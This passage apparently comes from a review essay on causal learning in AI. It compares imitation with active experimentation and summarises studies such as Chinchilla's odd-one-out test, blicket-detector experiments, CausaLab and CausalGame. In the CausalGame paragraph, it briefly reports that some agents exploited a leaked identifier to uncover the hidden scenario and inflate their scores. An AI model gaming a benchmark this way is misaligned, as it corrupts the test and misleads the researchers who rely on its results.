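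Any such leak should matter little. Vuorio, de Haan and colleagues point out in *Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference* (2022) that the error is small when most of the evidence about the hidden fact comes from outcomes, and large when most of it comes from the expert's choices. Ortega and colleagues likewise expected little harm when observations are informative enough. The 2023 results are therefore compatible with their argument, and show that imitation can work when the record contains the evidence behind the expert's decisions.

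Many real records leave out information that people used to decide what to do. Vuorio and colleagues give the example of drivers who have heard the forecast and slow down for ice that a self-driving car can't detect. A car trained on their driving could treat its own high speed as evidence that there is no ice. Scientists also choose experiments based on hunches and pilot results that they leave out of their published papers.

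Ortega and colleagues' remedy keeps an expert available during training to say what it would have done in each situation the agent reaches. Vuorio and colleagues let the imitator explore so it can learn to infer the hidden fact from outcomes. They also proved that recorded demonstrations alone can be enough under strong assumptions, including that there are infinitely many of them and each is infinitely long.

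To treat its own words as interventions, a language model would have to tell them apart from other people's. Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, found that models trained only to predict text barely do this. After further training as assistants, larger models predicted the next word more confidently when the preceding text was their own. This shows that these models detect the difference, but not that they stop treating their own statements as evidence.

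### Limits of learning by imitation

Lampinen and colleagues cite evidence from people, animals and artificial agents that active learning can be much more effective than passive learning, and they expect agents with some active training to develop more robust causal strategies. In a later comparison that fits this expectation, *Towards Provable Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that agents trained by reward learned better policies than agents trained by imitation in tasks with safety constraints.

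The training data were also unusually good. Every record came from an optimal or near-optimal expert, and there were enough episodes that no agent saw the same one twice. A person learning from real scientific papers would have to deal with badly designed experiments and mistaken conclusions.

The graphs were small and had no loops, whereas many real systems have feedback, such as prices and demand, which affect each other. The researchers had defined the few possible experiments in advance. The agents' networks also accepted only a fixed number of variables, so an agent trained on five couldn't have processed a sixth.

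## What do the results say about language models?

Lampinen and colleagues ended the 2023 study by testing Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters (adjustable weights). Chinchilla had learned only by predicting the next word of text, with no fine-tuning, so anything it could do came from passive learning.

### The Chinchilla test

The researchers rewrote the odd-one-out task as text and reduced it to three objects. In each of three experiments, Chinchilla chose which object and feature to change, then wrote a short explanation of the result. It wrote out its reasoning before making the final choice.

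The prompt began with four worked episodes in which only two of the three features earned a reward, and the test episode rewarded the third. Chinchilla generalised to this held-out feature if the worked episodes contained either explanations or step-by-step reasoning, and most reliably if they contained both. It didn't generalise to the held-out feature when the examples had neither, although it had some success on new episodes with the familiar features. When the researchers added a fourth object to the final choice, Chinchilla did somewhat worse but stayed well above the 25% expected from guessing.

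This required Chinchilla to interpret an experiment, in a simple form, but not to choose one. The expert in the examples always tested colour, then shape, then texture, so Chinchilla could copy the order. Even when texture was the held-out feature, the examples showed the expert testing it and getting no reward. Chinchilla only had to notice that texture now earned a reward, write "texture" where the examples had "colour" or "shape", and find the object with the odd texture.

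In a follow-up, the expert stopped experimenting once it had found the right feature. With texture held out, the examples then never showed a test of texture, or more than one failed experiment. In the test episode, colour and shape would both fail, and Chinchilla would have to think of testing texture on its own. Its performance fell sharply. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that more examples might have fixed this, but they didn't test the idea.

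The researchers also sampled ten sets of four examples for each condition, scored each set on 20 episodes and used the best one in the prompt. Those episodes used only the two familiar features, so the selection didn't reveal the answer. But the results show how well Chinchilla could do with a well-chosen prompt, which may be much better than it would usually do.

### Can a system that learns from text go beyond association?

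In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, Pearl (2018) sorts causal questions into three levels: association, intervention and counterfactuals. Answering a question at one level requires information from that level or a higher one. Pearl concludes that a system that only fits observed data, "while making no reference to the world outside the data", can answer only questions about association, no matter how much data it has or how clever the fitting method is.

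*Causal Parrots* (Zečević, Willig and colleagues, 2023) applies a similar argument to language models. Text contains many statements of causal facts, such as "smoking causes cancer". A model can answer "yes" when asked whether smoking causes cancer because it has learned which words and sentences tend to occur together. The paper conjectures that language models do this whenever they seem to reason causally, reciting causal knowledge that they have no way to work out.

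Lampinen and colleagues reply that text isn't purely observational, because it includes reports of experiments and debugging, often with explanations. They suggest these explanations could serve as Pearl's "reference to the world outside the data".

Pearl's account is compatible with this reply. He says that children learn the effects of interventions through play, and his method can use data from controlled experiments. If a model's training text contains the results of experiments, his argument doesn't imply that the model is limited to association. But this doesn't show whether the model learned how to experiment or only what the experimenters concluded, and the parrots hypothesis requires only the latter.

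The 2023 study also hardly tests whether a model can predict the effect of an intervention without trying it, as in Pearl's example of banning cigarettes. The study's agents and Chinchilla could run experiments on the system in front of them before they had to use it.

Lampinen partly accepted the parrots account in a December 2023 interview on the Causal Bandits Podcast. He said that his results contradict it to some extent, because they show that models can learn a causal strategy and apply it somewhere new. But he added that ordinary text probably has many more correlations and fewer interventions than his training data, and that in most uses of language models, their behaviour could be closer to what the parrots paper describes. This was his own view, and the 2023 paper doesn't make the same concession.

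Testing models on invented systems is one way to rule out that they are reciting facts. A model may still have learned from text the general method of changing one thing at a time, but if it applies that method correctly to a new system, it is doing what the 2023 paper said was possible.

### Working out a new machine

Psychologists have long tested children with a "blicket detector", a machine that lights up when certain objects, called blickets, are placed on it. In some versions any one blicket is enough (an "or" rule), and in others all of them must be on the machine at once (an "and" rule). *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026) reports that in early tests of AI, agents trained by reward or by cloning failed on arrangements they hadn't seen in training, and the language models GPT-3 and PaLM couldn't infer the causes from observations.

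"And" rules require different experiments from "or" rules. Suppose there are four objects, of which A and B are blickets. Under an "or" rule, testing each object alone is enough to identify the blickets, because only A and B light the machine. Under an "and" rule, none of these four tests lights the machine, which leaves 11 possible sets of blickets (six pairs, four triples and all four objects). A better method is to start with every object on the machine and take each one off in turn, because the light goes out only when A or B is missing. The 2023 agents copied a routine of one intervention per variable, which would fail on this machine.

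In *Language Agents Mirror Human Causal Reasoning Biases* (2025), GX-Chen, Lin and colleagues turned the blicket test into a text game with four or eight objects and up to 32 steps. They tested models from early 2025 or before, including GPT-4o and two DeepSeek models. The models did worse with eight objects than with four, and worse with "and" rules than with "or" rules. A program that always took the most informative action solved games with either rule every time, in a similar number of steps for each.

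The researchers also measured how well models chose experiments separately from how well they interpreted them. They measured choice by counting how many explanations an agent's tests had left open. Some models, including DeepSeek's reasoning model, sometimes did worse than choosing actions at random. They measured interpretation by giving every model the same records of the ideal program's tests. The models then did better on "and" rules, but only DeepSeek's reasoning model came close to a perfect score. It could interpret good experiments well but was bad at choosing them, so doing well at one is weak evidence of doing well at the other.

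Like human adults, most of the models leaned towards "or" rules even when the evidence favoured "and", whereas four-year-olds followed the evidence. GX-Chen and colleagues removed the gap between the two rules by having a model list many distinct hypotheses, treat them as equally likely and choose actions to eliminate as many as possible. This suggests that the model could handle "and" rules but rarely considered them without help.

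Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026), in *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, ran a similar test on people and newer models. In the two main conditions, 102 adults explored a four-object machine themselves, and another 102 each watched one explorer's tests and results. Six language models explored the machine in 48 trials each. To succeed, participants had to name exactly the right objects and the right rule, so the test covers both choosing and interpreting experiments.

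| | "And" rule | "Or" rule |
|---|---|---|
| Adults who explored | 34 of 51 (67%) | 48 of 51 (94%) |
| GPT-5 | 22 of 24 (92%) | 24 of 24 (100%) |
| GPT-5-mini | 15 of 24 (63%) | 23 of 24 (96%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 of 24 (42%) | 19 of 24 (79%) |
| DeepSeek reasoner | 8 of 24 (33%) | 24 of 24 (100%) |
| o4-mini | 6 of 24 (25%) | 18 of 24 (75%) |
| DeepSeek chat | 1 of 24 (4%) | 11 of 24 (46%) |

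GPT-5 did better than the average adult on both rules. When it succeeded on the "and" rule, it used about as many tests as successful adults did (10.4 against 11.2). Samiei and colleagues say that even strong models generally remain below "top human performance", but they define top humans as participants with perfect accuracy, so no model could have beaten them. However, each model's 24 trials per rule were six arrangements repeated four times with sampling randomness turned off, so they provide less evidence than 24 independent trials would.

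The human results are also relevant to passive learning. With "and" rules, 69% of the adults who explored identified the right objects, compared with 45% of those who watched, although both groups saw the same tests and results. Evidently, people don't always learn everything an experiment shows just by seeing its data. But these adults were learning about one machine, whereas the 2023 agents learned from records how to experiment on new ones.

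### Right answers from the wrong graph

A blicket machine has only one effect, so there is little causal structure to get wrong. *CausaLab* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) generates a new random causal graph for each episode, which links the properties of imaginary crystals. An agent sees records of earlier crystals and can intervene on one crystal. It must predict the resonance frequency of another crystal and write down the graph. The graph's F1 score runs from 0 to 1 and falls with every missing or spurious arrow.

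On graphs with six variables, GPT-5.2 at a high reasoning setting predicted the frequency correctly 92% of the time from records alone, but its graph score was only 0.47. When it could also intervene, its accuracy fell to 80% and its graph score rose to 0.80.

The high accuracy without interventions isn't so surprising, because the frequency follows a fixed formula and the agent can see the crystal's other properties. With enough records, it can fit the formula without knowing how those properties affect each other. Nobody intervenes on the crystal whose frequency it predicts, so the prediction is a question about association in Pearl's terms. The graph score is the better measure of causal knowledge here, and it rose when the agent could experiment.

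Yang and colleagues also gave GPT-5-mini a ready-made series of informative interventions instead of letting it choose its own. On four-variable graphs, its prediction accuracy rose from 48% to 90%, but its score for recovering the graph fell.

When agents did choose their own experiments, they often stopped too soon. They left about half of their allowed interventions unused, and the failed runs ended with hypotheses that contradicted data the agents had already collected. Making GPT-5-mini check its hypothesis against the data before answering raised its accuracy from 48% to 60%. The agents' interventions shift a variable without cutting its links to its usual causes, so they are weaker than those in the 2019 and 2023 studies.

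*CausalGame* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) added hidden confounders, measurement error and misleading samples. An agent designs drones and can send out 200 of them in up to ten batches, but it sees damage only on those that return. In one scenario, bad weather can destroy a drone's antenna, and a working antenna helps the enemy find the drone. Most survivors therefore have broken antennas. An agent might conclude that it should strengthen the antenna, but doing so would get more drones shot down. To discover that, it has to test designs that its first data seem to rule out.

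The best of 30 models, Claude Opus 4.5, reached 68.0% survival, while the best possible designs reach 78–85% depending on the scenario. Only 5–7% of sessions earned any credit for causal reasoning in the agent's written report. An agent could understand the mechanism and explain it badly, but the agents' actions also point to poor understanding, since they tried too few designs and often drifted away from good ones they had found. Before the researchers fixed a leaked identifier, some agents used it to find the hidden scenario, which raised survival in the affected trials by an average of 18.5 points.

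These scores are for models from around the end of 2025, and stronger ones have come out since. The scores also don't contradict GPT-5's success with the blicket machine, because every test of that machine gives a clear and complete result, while the drone agents had to work out what was missing from their data.

### Inferring causes from a description

*Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* compared more than 20 models with people on a task that involved no experiments, only judgments about two causes of a single effect. If the effect has occurred and one cause is known to be present, the other becomes less likely, because the first already explains the effect. People don't lower their estimate of the other cause enough, but most of the models didn't share that bias, and their reasoning was more rule-based. So although the models share adults' preference for "or" rules, they don't resemble adults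 in all causal judgments.

In *Why LLMs Fail at Causal Discovery and How Interventional Agents Escape*, Roy and Parbhoo (2026) used a benchmark that lists which variables correlate and which are independent, then asks whether a claim about the causal graph must be true. They argue that common training methods can't solve such problems reliably when the graphs are large. Their proof treats a model as a scoring rule over fixed features. If the features of a right and a wrong answer have a similarity of at least 1 − δ, their scores can differ by at most

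Bκ√(2δ)

where B limits the size of the weights and κ the size of the features. Making δ 100 times smaller shrinks the largest possible gap tenfold. In large graphs, the right and wrong answers share nearly all their words, so the gap becomes too small to rely on. However, the proof assumes that training barely changes the model's internal features, which need not hold for a real language model. On the benchmark's small graphs, a fine-tuned model with 7 billion parameters scored 92.0 out of 100.

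Roy and Parbhoo instead ask an unmodified model simple questions, such as whether one variable would change if someone set another. A separate program uses the answers to update the probabilities of the candidate graphs. With this method, GLM-5.1's score rose from 34.2 to 93.2.

The "interventions" here are only questions to the model, and nobody changes anything in a real or simulated system. In the paper's own example, setting X changes Z in the chain X → Y → Z but not in the fork X ← Y → Z. Both graphs produce the same pattern of correlations, so the model gets the same description in both cases and can't answer correctly for both. The method may help a model reason about the information it has, but it can't supply the evidence from an experiment on X, which would tell the two graphs apart. The results on larger graphs are also hard to interpret, because every correct answer there is "no",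 so a program that always said "no" would get a perfect score.

### What active training adds

Chinchilla was trained only passively, unlike the leading models in the newer tests. Lampinen and colleagues noted in 2023 that many deployed models also go through reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards a model according to people's preferences among its own answers. On the Causal Bandits Podcast, Lampinen compared this training to methods that let an agent practice recovering when its own actions lead to situations its training data didn't cover.

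Reasoning models such as GPT-5 are trained further with reinforcement learning, so GPT-5's 22 successes out of 24 are weak evidence about what a model can learn from text alone. A better test would compare one model's performance on the same blicket machine before and after its active training.

The ACE system of Cooper and Velasquez comes close to this. They began with Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small pretrained language model, which proposes four interventions at each step. The model is given the causal graph, and a separate learner uses the results to estimate how strongly each cause acts, so the test measures only the choice of experiments. On a five-variable graph, the model eventually made 99.8% of its interventions on the two causes of the only variable with more than one cause, compared with the 40% they would have received if interventions were spread evenly.

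Cooper and Velasquez credit part of this to causal knowledge the model had learned from scientific text. To check the value of training, they replaced the model's proposals with random ones, and the average error rose from 0.92 to 2.10. But they didn't report how the pretrained model did before this training, so it's unclear how much the model learned from text and how much it learned by trying experiments.
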